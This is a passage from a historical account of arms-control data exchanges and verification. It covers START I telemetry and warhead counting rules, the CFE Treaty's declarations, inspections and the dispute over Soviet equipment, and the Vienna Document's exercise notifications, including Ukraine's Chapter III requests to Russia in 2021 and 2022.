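A false entry was hard to maintain because the notices and six-monthly lists had to agree with one another. Each mobile land-based missile had its own identifier, which appeared in the notices of its movements. If Russia reported that a missile had left one base for another, the next list had to show one fewer at the first base and one more at the second. American inspectors could then visit either base, since the treaty allowed up to 15 inspections a year to check updated data.

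Some of the errors inspectors caught were trivial. At a naval museum in Washington, Russian inspectors noticed a dummy Poseidon missile that had been there since 1980 but was missing from the American list. In the State Department's *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002), the United States calls the omission inadvertent and promises to add the dummy to the next update. This dispute was far easier to settle than the Vienna dispute over Soviet troops, because both sides could look at the object and they had a procedure for correcting the list that didn't require anyone to admit to a lie.

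The system had one large gap, because a party that scattered its forces in a real crisis could suspend most START notifications. The 1988 duty to announce launches still applied. The exception protected missiles when they were most likely to be attacked, which was also when a rival would most want to know where they were going. The Federation of American Scientists reproduces the official commentary on this rule.

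### Listening to missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to the ground. A rival who can record and read them learns a good deal about the missile. START I required each side to broadcast all its telemetry, and banned encrypting it, jamming it, sending it on narrow radio beams, or recording it in a capsule instead of transmitting it.

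After the test, the missile's owner also had to hand over its own recordings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, as later amended, set a deadline of 65 days. The tapes came with a guide to the data format and a record of the missile's acceleration, which had at least five readings a second and was normally accurate to better than a tenth of a metre per second squared. The two governments also supplied each other with equipment to play the tapes.

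The owner had to explain only the measurements on the tape that showed acceleration, stage separation, and the commands and times for releasing the warheads. These bore directly on the treaty's limits, because acceleration helps an analyst work out how much weight a missile can carry, and the releases show how many warheads it can deliver.

The treaty allowed exceptions for up to eleven test flights a year, and a flight that used both encryption and a capsule counted twice. A party could encrypt data only from tests of old types it had withdrawn, and from two tests a year of one type still in service. Even then, it could encrypt only data from the front section of the missile after it had separated from the rest. The two sides could therefore protect some details of their warheads while still disclosing how the missiles carrying them performed.

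### How 336 missiles became 2,688 warheads

Satellite images can show silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. The parties to START I instead used a counting rule, which attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number of deployed missiles of that type.

On 1 January 2009 the United States declared 336 deployed Trident II submarine missiles. START I attributed eight warheads to each, so the State Department's *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2009) lists 336 × 8 = 2,688 warheads. If the navy had actually put five warheads on each missile, it would have deployed 1,680, but the declaration would still have listed 2,688. Empty launch tubes counted too, so a submarine in dock with its 24 missiles removed still added 24 × 8 = 192 warheads to the total.

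For bombers, the declared count could instead be too low. The treaty counted each of the 94 American B-52s equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, or 940 in total, but allowed each to carry up to twenty, or 1,880 in total. It counted a bomber with other nuclear weapons as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. The full totals declared that day, 5,576 warheads for the United States and 3,909 for Russia, were not counts of actual warheads.

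By July 2001, Ukraine had sent all its nuclear warheads to Russia, but according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*, it still had weapons that counted under START because it had not finished dismantling the missiles and bombers that had carried the warheads.

The rule worked because the declared number was also a limit. The State Department's *START Treaty* forbids a party to test or deploy a missile with more warheads than the number attributed to it, and the other side could use telemetry to detect a test that exceeded this limit. For a new type of missile, the number was normally the most warheads the owner had released, or simulated releasing, in any test.

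A state could still test a large missile with one warhead and add more later, so the treaty also set a minimum warhead count for most new types. The minimum was 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on that type, rounded down. A new missile able to carry 2,000 kilograms, with a lightest warhead of 150 kilograms, would count as having at least five warheads, since 800 ÷ 150 is about 5.3.

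A party could lower the number attributed to an existing type, within limits. The Soviet Union, for example, reduced its SS-N-18 submarine missile from seven warheads to three. For deep cuts, a party usually had to destroy the platform that held the warheads and fit a new one, which made it harder to restore the old number. The 2010 treaty dropped attribution for missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) notes that the treaty counts the warheads actually on them.

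### What the public could see

The INF memorandum was public, including the coordinates of the bases, and a footnote gave a State Department telephone number for questions about the site diagrams and photographs. Under START I, the parties gave each other more information but released less to the public. Either party could publish the September 1990 data and the photographs of weapons, but it needed the other side's agreement to publish that side's coordinates or site diagrams. The parties had to consult each other before releasing any later data.

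The public received summary totals twice a year. Kristensen writes in *New START Data Exchange* that a much fuller unclassified version existed, with figures for each weapon and facility. He was told that the two governments did not publish it because Russia objected, but that the US government would send a copy to anyone who asked.

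## Declaring conventional forces: the CFE Treaty, 1990–2007

The INF Treaty and START I covered missiles and bombers, and each had only two signatories. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) extended the data exchange to tanks, guns and aircraft, and to all 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, who signed it in Paris on 19 November 1990. Earlier troop talks in Vienna had failed, and the two sides still had no agreed figures while they were negotiating the CFE Treaty. In March 1990 a British member of parliament asked what proportion of the Warsaw Pact's forces was not Soviet. Hansard (1990) records the minister's answer that nobody could say precisely until the states exchanged data on agreed definitions.

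### Ceilings and zones

The treaty set equal ceilings for both blocs on five categories of weapon, which it called "treaty-limited equipment". It defined each category in detail. A tank, for example, was a tracked armoured vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes empty and had a gun of at least 75 millimetres that could rotate 360 degrees. The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1993) also lists the existing models by name, from the American M-1 to the Soviet T-34 of the Second World War.

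The table compares the ceilings with the forces each bloc declared in November 1990. The declared totals come from a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces.

| Category | Ceiling for each bloc | Ceiling for any one state | Warsaw Pact declared | NATO declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
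| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

NATO's count of its own tanks had also changed, from 16,424 in November 1988 to the 25,091 it now declared. German unification had just added East German tanks, but even without any German tanks the total would have been 17,958. Much of the increase presumably came from the new counting rules, which included tanks in storage.

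Equal totals would not prevent a surprise attack if one bloc could mass its tanks on the German border. The treaty therefore set lower limits for central Europe, in three zones that fitted inside one another, and a separate limit for the northern and southern flanks. These are the limits for each bloc's active units:

| Zone | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, the Benelux countries, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | 7,500 | 11,250 | 5,000 |
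| The same, plus Denmark, France, Italy, Britain and four western Soviet military districts | 10,300 | 19,260 | 9,100 |
| The same, plus Spain, Portugal and two Soviet districts further east | 11,800 | 21,400 | 11,000 |
| Flanks, including Norway, Greece, part of Turkey, Romania, Bulgaria and four other Soviet districts | 4,700 | 5,900 | 6,000 |

Each bloc could keep another 3,500 tanks in fenced storage sites, but a state had to give 42 days' notice before taking out more than a few for repair.

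### What each state declared

In the Vienna talks the Warsaw Pact had refused to break its totals down by unit. The CFE Treaty required exactly that. Under the rules in the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information*, each state sent all the others:

- its command structure, from the highest headquarters down to brigades and regiments
- its total holdings of each type of equipment, overall and by zone
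- the holdings and location of each unit and storage site
- equipment outside the armed forces, such as tanks held by internal security troops
- the sites open to inspection, and the airports through which inspectors would arrive

The states exchanged this information at signature and again when the treaty took effect. After that they updated it every 15 December, with figures for the coming 1 January. A state also had to give 42 days' notice of any permanent change in its command structure. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 per cent or more, the state had to notify the others within five days. As under START, a state could receive a figure without accepting it.

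In July 1992 the parties signed a second agreement, CFE-1A, in which each accepted a limit on its own military personnel. According to NTI, they also agreed to exchange personnel figures and let inspectors check them, although the agreement was only politically binding. The earlier talks on the same subject had lasted more than a decade, but by 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed and its former troops were leaving central Europe anyway.

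### One brigade, from the list to the inspection

Suppose a tank brigade has 90 T-72 tanks and 18 howitzers. Under the treaty's rules, the list of the command structure gives the brigade's name, the two headquarters above it, and a record number that stays the same every year. A second list gives its equipment by type and its location to the nearest ten seconds of latitude and longitude, or within about 300 metres. A third list names the site where it is based and counts the brigade as one "object of verification", a unit or facility that inspectors may choose to visit.

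If the brigade receives nine more tanks in March, its tank holdings rise by 10 per cent, so its government must notify the other parties within five days. If the army plans to disband the brigade, the government must notify them 42 days ahead.

An inspection begins with at least 36 hours' notice, which names the inspectors and the airport but not the site. Up to nine inspectors arrive and, between one and sixteen hours later, name the site they want to visit. Their hosts must normally get them there within nine hours. On arrival they receive a diagram of the site and have half an hour to choose which brigade to inspect. An officer then briefs them on what is there and must explain any difference from the latest figures.

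If only 74 of the 90 tanks are present, the officer must say where the other 16 are. Because more than 15 per cent of the tanks are missing, the inspectors may go there and count them. They may enter any building that normally holds equipment covered by the treaty. Their escorts can refuse access to rooms reachable only through doors no more than two metres wide, which are too narrow for a tank. The escorts may also shroud sensitive equipment, but they must say whether there is a tank underneath. Finally, the inspectors write a report listing the number and type of weapons they saw, and the escorts countersign it and add comments if they wish.

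The number of inspections depended on the number of units declared. In the first 120 days, each state had to accept inspections of 20 per cent of its objects of verification. The share fell to 10 per cent a year during the three years of reductions and eventually settled at 15 per cent. Inspectors could also ask to search an undeclared area of up to 65 square kilometres. The host could refuse such a "challenge inspection", but then had to give reasonable assurance that the area contained no limited equipment.

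### The equipment that moved before the treaty

On 18 November 1990, the day before the signing of the CFE Treaty, delegates stacked their data books on long tables in the Hofburg Palace in Vienna and collected everyone else's. Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, said the exchange had the "aura of a bazaar". Within days, several Western governments were questioning the Soviet figures, which were far below those of two years earlier. The inspection agency's history (Federation of American Scientists copy) gives Soviet holdings west of the Urals at three dates.

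| Category | July 1988 | August 1990 | November 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |

American officials told President Bush that the Soviet declaration was 20,000 to 40,000 items short. Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed, exported or converted some of the equipment and sent much of the rest east of the Ural Mountains, where the treaty did not apply. They added that this should have surprised nobody. General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, had described many of the movements at the Pentagon in early October, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had sent the figures to Secretary of State James Baker on 13 October.

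The declaration agreed with Shevardnadze's letter, but that proved little because both came from the same government. Stronger evidence came in January 1991, when American intelligence cut its own estimate of the shortfall to between 2,000 and 3,000 items. The original estimate had been roughly ten times too high. American analysts corrected it in about two months, whereas errors of that size during the missile gap had taken them years to correct.

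Moving the equipment was legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, more than 50,000 pieces went east. This greatly reduced what the Soviet Union would have to destroy, since each state had to come down from its declared holdings to its own ceiling. With a ceiling of 13,150 tanks, the Soviet Union would have had to eliminate 28,430 from the 1988 figure, but only 7,544 from the declared figure. A party has good reason to rearrange its forces before a baseline is set if it knows the date in advance and the baseline determines how much it must give up.

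The move also cut the number of Soviet objects of verification from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000, which lowered the inspection quota for the first 120 days from about 300 to fewer than 200. The Soviet explanation was weaker on this point, because the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other diplomats in October to expect 1,600 objects at signature.

### Tanks in the navy

The more serious quarrel was about equipment that had stayed west of the Urals. The Soviet command had transferred three army divisions to the naval infantry and created new coastal defence forces. These units had 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which guarded nuclear missiles, had another 1,701 armoured vehicles. The Soviet Union argued that none of this equipment counted, because the treaty did not cover navies and the rocket troops' vehicles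 were for internal security.

The other 21 signatories rejected this. Under the treaty's counting rules, whether a tank counted depended on its type and location, with a short list of exceptions that did not include naval infantry. If a state could exempt a division by renaming it, the ceilings would do little to limit that state's forces.

The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada raised the matter in the Joint Consultative Group, the body in Vienna where all the parties discussed compliance. The treaty provided for two sessions a year, but the group met almost continuously from late November. It could decide only by consensus, so the Soviet Union could block any ruling against itself. The parties had 90 days to correct their first declarations, and in February 1991 the Soviet Union used this procedure to accept that some smaller holdings counted, including the tanks and artillery of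 its internal security troops. Almost 5,500 items remained in dispute, and Baker announced that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate.

Direct talks had gone no better. In December the American negotiator James Woolsey told the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, that the United States would accept his position "over my dead body". In March Baker told his Soviet counterpart that of 22 signatories "only one has changed the rules". Mikhail Gorbachev finally sent Moiseyev to Washington in May. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, Moiseyev had orders not to come home until he had resolved the problem.

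The settlement was a legally binding Soviet statement, which the other 21 states accepted at a special conference in Vienna on 14 June 1991. The naval and coastal units kept their equipment, but the Soviet Union agreed to remove an equal amount from its other forces so that it would still meet its ceilings. Those units would be open only to challenge inspections. The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles stayed outside the ceilings, but their number could not rise.

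Neither side had to admit that it had misread the treaty. The official American commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, explains that the drafters referred to equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories" so that they would not have to say whether the treaty limited it. They also closed the loophole by agreeing that in future all such equipment on land in the area would count, whichever organisation held it, unless a document specifically exempted it. The Soviet Union had promised to eliminate half of 933 tanks inside the treaty area, and the lawyers noticed that this came to 466.5. A Soviet negotiator called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank, so they settled on 467.

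The Soviet Union made a separate political pledge to the Joint Consultative Group that it would destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved east of the Urals. Inspectors would not be able to visit, so the work had to be visible to satellites.

This dispute was easier to settle than the one over troop numbers in the 1970s because, by the end, both sides were using the same Soviet figures and disagreed only about which of them counted. The settlement also depended on American pressure, since the Soviet Union wanted the treaty and Bush was withholding it. Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Germany resented this and complained that the two largest powers were settling everyone's treaty between themselves.

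### Where a base ends

The Joint Consultative Group did better with a dispute over site diagrams in 1992. The parties had begun to apply the treaty that July, after the successor states divided up the Soviet Union's allowance. On 5 August, American inspectors visited a Russian artillery brigade at Shuya. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Declared Site Access*, the site diagram left out some of the areas the brigade shared with other units, and the escorts would not let the inspectors into those areas. The same thing happened to inspectors at a rocket artillery brigade in Osipovichi, Belarus, later that month.

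Several governments had redrawn their bases so that each unit was a separate site. In one barracks, the left half of a dormitory belonged to one site and the right half to another. Inspectors therefore had to name the unit they wanted to see at the airport. Hansen warned the group in September that a host could use the next nine hours to move tanks across the road into a unit the inspectors had not named.

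The Americans supported their complaint with maps made from satellite photographs, and recorded eight "ambiguities" in inspection reports. Russian diplomats promised new diagrams, but Russian officers kept using the old ones, so allied teams went back to check. The data exchange of 15 December 1992 contained corrected entries, and later inspections confirmed that Russia had changed its practice, though Belarus and Ukraine had not. In Russia's case, declarations, inspections and satellites had worked together as the negotiators intended, and none of them would have solved the problem alone.

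### What the treaty achieved

By the deadline of November 1995, the parties had eliminated 47,424 weapons, about 95 per cent of the number required. In *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements*, Wallner (1997) breaks this down into 18,295 tanks, 17,435 armoured combat vehicles, 9,349 pieces of artillery, 2,096 aircraft and 249 helicopters. Inspectors had made 2,351 visits and found most of the declared information to be accurate.

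On average, states in the eastern group received more than twice as many inspections as they carried out, and four of them carried out none. NATO members coordinated their inspections and shared the results. In 1994 they offered the eastern states access to their database of declarations and inspection reports, and all but Moldova used it.

Wallner also lists many compliance problems. Belarus stopped destroying weapons for most of 1995, saying it lacked the money. Armenia, Azerbaijan and Belarus exceeded their limits, and fighting kept inspectors out of parts of the Caucasus. Some states missed deadlines or sent inconsistent figures, usually because their officials were overworked or had no information from war zones. Wallner rejects that explanation for Russia's figures on its flanks, which he says Russia had "prettified" by almost 50 per cent. Four years after the June 1991 settlement,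 Russia had left out its marines, coastal troops and other forces.

By the end of 1995, Russia had also destroyed only about a third of the equipment it had promised to destroy east of the Urals. General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group that destroying it was too expensive, and that the equipment was no threat because the weather had ruined it. In 1996 the parties extended the deadline to 2000 and agreed that leaving tanks outdoors with their hatches open could, under certain conditions, count as destroying them.

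### A treaty between two blocs

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty took effect, but the treaty still divided its parties into two groups with equal ceilings. At a conference in Oslo in June 1992, the parties put the Soviet successor states and the former Pact members into one group. This placed Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, under a shared ceiling.

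The flank limits caused the most trouble. They had made sense for the Soviet Union, which could spread its forces across several republics, but they allowed Russia only 700 tanks and 580 armoured combat vehicles in active units across more than half of its European territory. That area included the North Caucasus, where Russia went to war in Chechnya in December 1994. In 1996 the parties shrank the flank zone and raised the limits within it. In return, Russia agreed to report its flank holdings every six months and to accept ten extra inspections a year in the areas removed from the zone.

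When Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, their tanks still counted towards the eastern ceiling. Russia complained that an enlarged NATO could exceed the western ceiling. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022) calls this argument false, because the ceilings applied to the treaty's western group, which never included the new members. That is legally correct, but Russia objected because the treaty's groups no longer matched the alliances.

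The parties agreed on a replacement in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. The adapted treaty replaced the bloc ceilings with a national ceiling for each state's own equipment and a territorial ceiling for all equipment on its soil, including that of foreign forces. It raised the inspection quota to 20 per cent. It also allowed new states to join, which mattered for Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania because they had left the treaty area in 1991 and had no limits.

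All 30 parties had to ratify the adapted treaty before it could enter into force. Russia had promised in Istanbul to withdraw its forces from Moldova and reduce those in Georgia, and the NATO states refused to ratify until it had done so. Russia replied that these promises were political commitments separate from the treaty. In 2002 it announced that it was within the new weapons limits. According to NTI, only Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan completed ratification, while Ukraine ratified but never deposited the documents. Conferences in 2006 and June 2007 failed to resolve the dispute, and in July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty.

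## Announcing exercises and troop strength: from Helsinki to the Vienna Document, 1975–2022

After Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, its neighbours still received figures on its army every December under a different agreement, the Vienna Document. That agreement does not limit how many soldiers a state may keep or use in exercises, but it requires the state to tell the others in time. Diplomats call this kind of commitment a confidence- and security-building measure. Khrushchev had rejected Open Skies in 1955 partly because it would disclose forces without reducing them, but from 1975 his successors gradually accepted measures that did the same.

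### From 25,000 troops to 9,000

An army gathering for an exercise looks much like an army gathering for an attack, so the first of these measures dealt with exercises. Under the Helsinki Final Act, which 35 states signed on 1 August 1975, each state would announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. The commitment was weak, since the act's *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament* says that it rests "upon a voluntary basis" and lets each host decide whether to invite observers. In the Soviet Union, the commitment covered only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of the European borders. An American briefing paper in the Ford Library calls the measures "modest but significant" and notes that the smaller European countries had urged them.

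Negotiations on stronger measures opened in Stockholm in January 1984. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, the delegates spent the first eighteen months arguing about the purpose of the conference. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted general declarations, while NATO wanted specific duties, including inspection. The Soviet Union agreed to inspection in the late summer of 1986, a few weeks before it accepted missile inspections in principle at Reykjavik. The conference had to end by 19 September, so the delegates stopped the clock that evening and finished on the 22nd.

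The Stockholm Document covered Europe as far as the Urals and was the first of these agreements to include inspections that the host could not refuse. A government that doubted a neighbour's compliance could name an area to inspect and give its reasons. The neighbour had to reply within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area from the ground or the air. The host could dispute the reasons for the request, but this did not delay the inspection. Inspectors had no right to enter military installations, and no state had to accept more than three inspections a year.

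The Stockholm Document also came close to limiting very large exercises. A state could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless it had announced it by 15 November of the previous year, or a year before that if the exercise involved more than 75,000. A state could still assemble a very large force for an exercise, but doing so at short notice would break its commitment.

| Agreement | Exercises a state must announce | Notice | Exercises open to observers |
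|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | More than 25,000 troops | 21 days | At the host's discretion |
| Stockholm, 1986 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | 17,000 troops |
| Vienna, 1990 | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | 17,000 troops |
| Vienna, 1992 to 2011 | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

Amphibious landings and parachute drops had lower thresholds because a small force of that kind can do a lot of damage quickly. From 1986, states had to announce any that involved at least 3,000 troops.

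### What the Vienna Document requires

The states adopted the first Vienna Document in 1990 and reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. It eventually applied to all 57 members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which grew out of the Helsinki conference. Its members include neutral countries, such as Switzerland, that never joined the CFE Treaty. The document's commitments are political, so breaking them does not violate a treaty.

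The main addition in CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) was an annual exchange of military information, which NATO had asked for at Stockholm without success. Each state sends the others a list on the same yearly schedule as under the CFE Treaty. Like the CFE lists, it covers the command structure and the location and equipment of each unit. It also gives the authorised number of personnel in each land combat unit.

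The personnel figure is the number of posts in the unit, which may differ from the number of soldiers. A government would declare 4,000 for a brigade with 4,000 posts and 2,500 soldiers. This avoids some of the trouble that made the Vienna troop talks fail, because a government can look up a unit's authorised strength, while the number of soldiers in barracks changes every week. But the figure is less informative, because it does not change when an army fills its empty posts, which is one of the things armies do before a war.

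Each state also reports which major weapons it plans to deploy in the coming year, how many, and whether they will add to existing weapons or replace them. It sends the others its military budget within two months of approving it, in a standard United Nations format, and they have two months to ask questions.

A state announcing an exercise has to give other states detailed information about it. Suppose a state plans to train two brigades with 10,000 troops from 1 September. It should already have listed the exercise in the calendar it circulated the previous November. By 21 July it sends a notification giving the exercise's purpose, the level of command, the number of troops from each country, the tanks and artillery, the expected number of aircraft sorties, and the area and dates of each phase. If it raises the number of troops to 14,000, it must also invite up to two observers from every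 other state, brief them daily with maps, and let them watch the main combat units.

The Vienna Document kept the inspections, with a limit of three a year, and added evaluation visits to check the annual list. Each state must accept one visit a year for every sixty units it reports, or part of sixty, up to fifteen. A state with 130 units would have to accept three visits, whereas 130 objects of verification under the CFE Treaty's 15 per cent rule would have meant about twenty inspections. The lighter checking suits an agreement without ceilings, because a state has less to gain by understating its forces when it would not have to destroy the surplus.

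The Vienna Document also lets a state ask another to explain worrying military activity, under a procedure that later versions placed in Chapter III. The activity must be "unusual and unscheduled", militarily significant, and carried out by forces away from their normal bases, but there is no troop threshold. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply does not satisfy the state that asked, it can call a meeting with the other state, or with all the states, within another 48 hours. Under the 1990 text, the states involved "undertake to be represented" when all the states meet.

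### How to keep an exercise small on paper

The rule on exercises applies to troops taking part in a "single activity" under a "single operational command". If an army trains 24,000 troops in three groups of 8,000, under three headquarters, it can treat them as three exercises and announce none of them. This is easier when an exercise spreads over several countries, because the part in each country may fall below the threshold. Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, points out that both NATO members and Russia and Belarus hold such exercises, and often deliberately keep the part in any one state below the threshold.

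States can also avoid the 42-day rule by calling a surprise exercise, because the Stockholm and Vienna texts exempt exercises that begin "without advance notice to the troops involved". The exemption lets commanders test how fast their units react. The host need only announce such an exercise when it starts, and need not invite observers unless it lasts more than 72 hours. In February 2014 Russia ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000 troops as its soldiers were seizing Crimea. The other states could hardly tell at the outset whether this was a drill or cover for a wider attack, which is the uncertainty the notice period was meant to remove.

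States also dispute the numbers. For their joint exercise Zapad in September 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 below the level at which they would have had to invite observers from every participating state. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, put the figure at more than 100,000. The gap depends largely on which drills count as part of Zapad, because Russia held others at about the same time and counted them separately. Satellite images can show tanks in a field but not which headquarters commands them or whether two drills belong to the same exercise.

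States also announced fewer exercises for reasons other than evasion. Graef reports that notifications fell sharply after the Cold War largely because armies were training in much smaller groups, often for missions abroad or on computers. Since 2005, most notifications have been either voluntary or made under a 2012 rule that requires a state with no exercise above the threshold to announce one below it. Graef also writes that for some states inspections became a "fair-weather instrument" that relied on trust in the host instead of testing that trust.

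Many governments saw the weakness. The OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *Parliamentary measure aims to modernize sharing of military information* (2012) describes an early proposal to lower the thresholds. By Graef's count, delegations have suggested more than 100 amendments since 2011, but the states have adopted only four, all minor. The German Federal Foreign Office, in *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025), blames Russia, which rejected a package from Germany and 33 other states in 2019. Russian negotiators preferred to carry out the existing version. Every change needed consensus, so the state whose exercises most worried the others could block it. Some still see the document as a model. Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, for example, proposes similar measures for military AI.

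### The build-up around Ukraine

The war in Ukraine had already shown one limit of the inspections. By October 2014, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vienna Document*, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states in five visits in Russia. But inspectors could not visit the parts of Ukraine that its government did not control, where they had the most to find out.

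In the spring of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine's border and in Crimea. Ukraine invoked Chapter III then, and again the following February.

| | Spring 2021 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine asks Russia for an explanation | 7 April | 11 February |
| Ukraine's first meeting | 10 April, Russia absent | 15 February, Russia absent |
| Joint meeting of all OSCE states | 14 April, no explanation from Russia | 18 February, Russia absent |
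| Ukraine's estimate of Russian troops | 110,000 | 126,500 to 150,000 |
| Outcome | Russia announces a withdrawal | Russia invades on 24 February |

The 2021 estimate comes from Tsymbaliuk (2021), Ukraine's ambassador in Vienna. The 2022 estimate is in the minutes of the February joint meeting, OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), which also include estimates of more than 1,800 tanks and 4,800 armoured combat vehicles. Ukraine also said at the meeting that Russia had left military equipment near the border in the withdrawal it announced in April 2021.

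Russia had stopped accepting inspections in January 2022, citing the pandemic, so the other states had one fewer way to check by the time of the second request. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, asked for "detailed explanations" of the activity near Ukraine and in Crimea, according to Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022). The 48-hour deadline passed on 13 February. Ukraine said a Russian letter arrived a few hours late and lacked substance, the Ukrainian public broadcaster Suspilne reported.

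Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, described the letter differently, according to Interfax's *Ukraine initiates joint session of OSCE Permanent Council, Security Cooperation Forum*. She said Russia had sent a formal reply on 14 February, stating that it was conducting no significant activity that required notice under the Vienna Document and that Chapter III therefore did not apply. Taken literally, this meant that no single Russian activity had reached 9,000 troops, while Ukraine counted at least 126,500 troops nearby.

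Russia could have defended the first half of that answer by treating each group of troops as a separate exercise, but the rules also cover forces that move to a place "to be concentrated" there, whether or not they exercise. The second half was weaker still, because Chapter III exists for activity that worries a neighbour and applies even to activity below the threshold for announcing exercises. Russia's best argument was that the procedure covers only unscheduled activity. In TASS's *Ukraine’s request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*, the Russian delegation called the activity "scheduled military exercises". But if the exercises were routine, Russia could easily have told the other states how many troops were taking part and when they would go home.

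On 17 February the Russian delegation told the other states that the warnings of an invasion were a myth. In its statement, in OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022), it listed the dates predicted for the invasion, the latest of them 16 February, and said that the invasion "of course, did not take place". It also quoted Ukrainian officials who had doubted that there would be one.

Belarus was more cooperative, at least in form, when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used the same procedure to ask it about Union Resolve 2022, a joint exercise with Russia on Belarusian soil. In a statement to the OSCE, Lithuania said it valued the willingness of Belarus "to engage in dialogue" and contrasted this with Russia's conduct towards Ukraine. Days later, Russian troops who had come to Belarus for the exercise crossed the border and advanced on Kyiv. When an exercise is really preparation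 for war, a polite answer might reassure neighbours whom a refusal would have kept worried.

### Failure or warning

On the simplest reading, the measures failed. Ukraine followed the procedure twice and learned nothing from Russia about the size, purpose or duration of the deployment. No other state could compel Russia to answer or even to attend. After the first attempt, one delegation told the OSCE that such measures "only work when participating States value transparency".

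At the joint meeting on 18 February, Canada asked what Russia had to hide if its claims were true, and called its refusal to attend "another clear signal" that it did not want to de-escalate. Canada also complained that Russia regularly used the Vienna Document to inspect other countries while obstructing their attempts to learn about its own forces. The inference from Russia's silence is sound as far as it goes, because a government with an innocent exercise can easily prove it, and should want to when its neighbours are preparing for war. Ukraine said that 44 states had come to its earlier meeting, so most of Europe saw Russia decline the chance to explain its exercise.

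But the silence was weak evidence of what Russia would do next. Russia had also refused to explain itself in April 2021, and did not invade that spring. If Russia would have refused whether it meant to threaten Ukraine or to attack it, the refusal could not show which it intended. The warning also added little to what governments already knew. Canada was relying on satellite images that contradicted Russia's claim that its troops were going home, and the United States had been warning of an invasion for months.

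The procedure's clearest result was a written Russian denial, on record with every OSCE state ten days before the invasion. This made it hard to describe the war afterwards as a misunderstanding. The measures in the Helsinki text were meant to reduce the dangers of "misunderstanding or miscalculation", and neither applies to a government that has already decided to attack. The invasion shows that these measures cannot stop a deliberate war. It is much weaker evidence about whether they help states that want to avoid one, since nobody can count the crises that an advance notice or a visit prevented.

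Russia permanently stopped implementing the Vienna Document in March 2022 and ended its annual submissions in 2023. Ukraine, by then at war, also stopped joining the annual exchange. Inspections and visits continue in much of the rest of the OSCE area, but Graef found that no state had invoked Chapter III since March 2022, even though the largest war in Europe since 1945 was being fought within the area the document covers.

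## New START in operation, 2011–2022

On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia and the United States exchanged up-to-date data on their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Russia shared its data on the usual date even though it had just refused to explain to its neighbours what its troops were doing near the Ukrainian border. *U.S., Russia Adhering to New Start Despite War* (Bugos, 2022) quotes the analyst Hans Kristensen, who found it "nothing short of amazing" that the two governments still exchanged classified information "as if nothing had happened".

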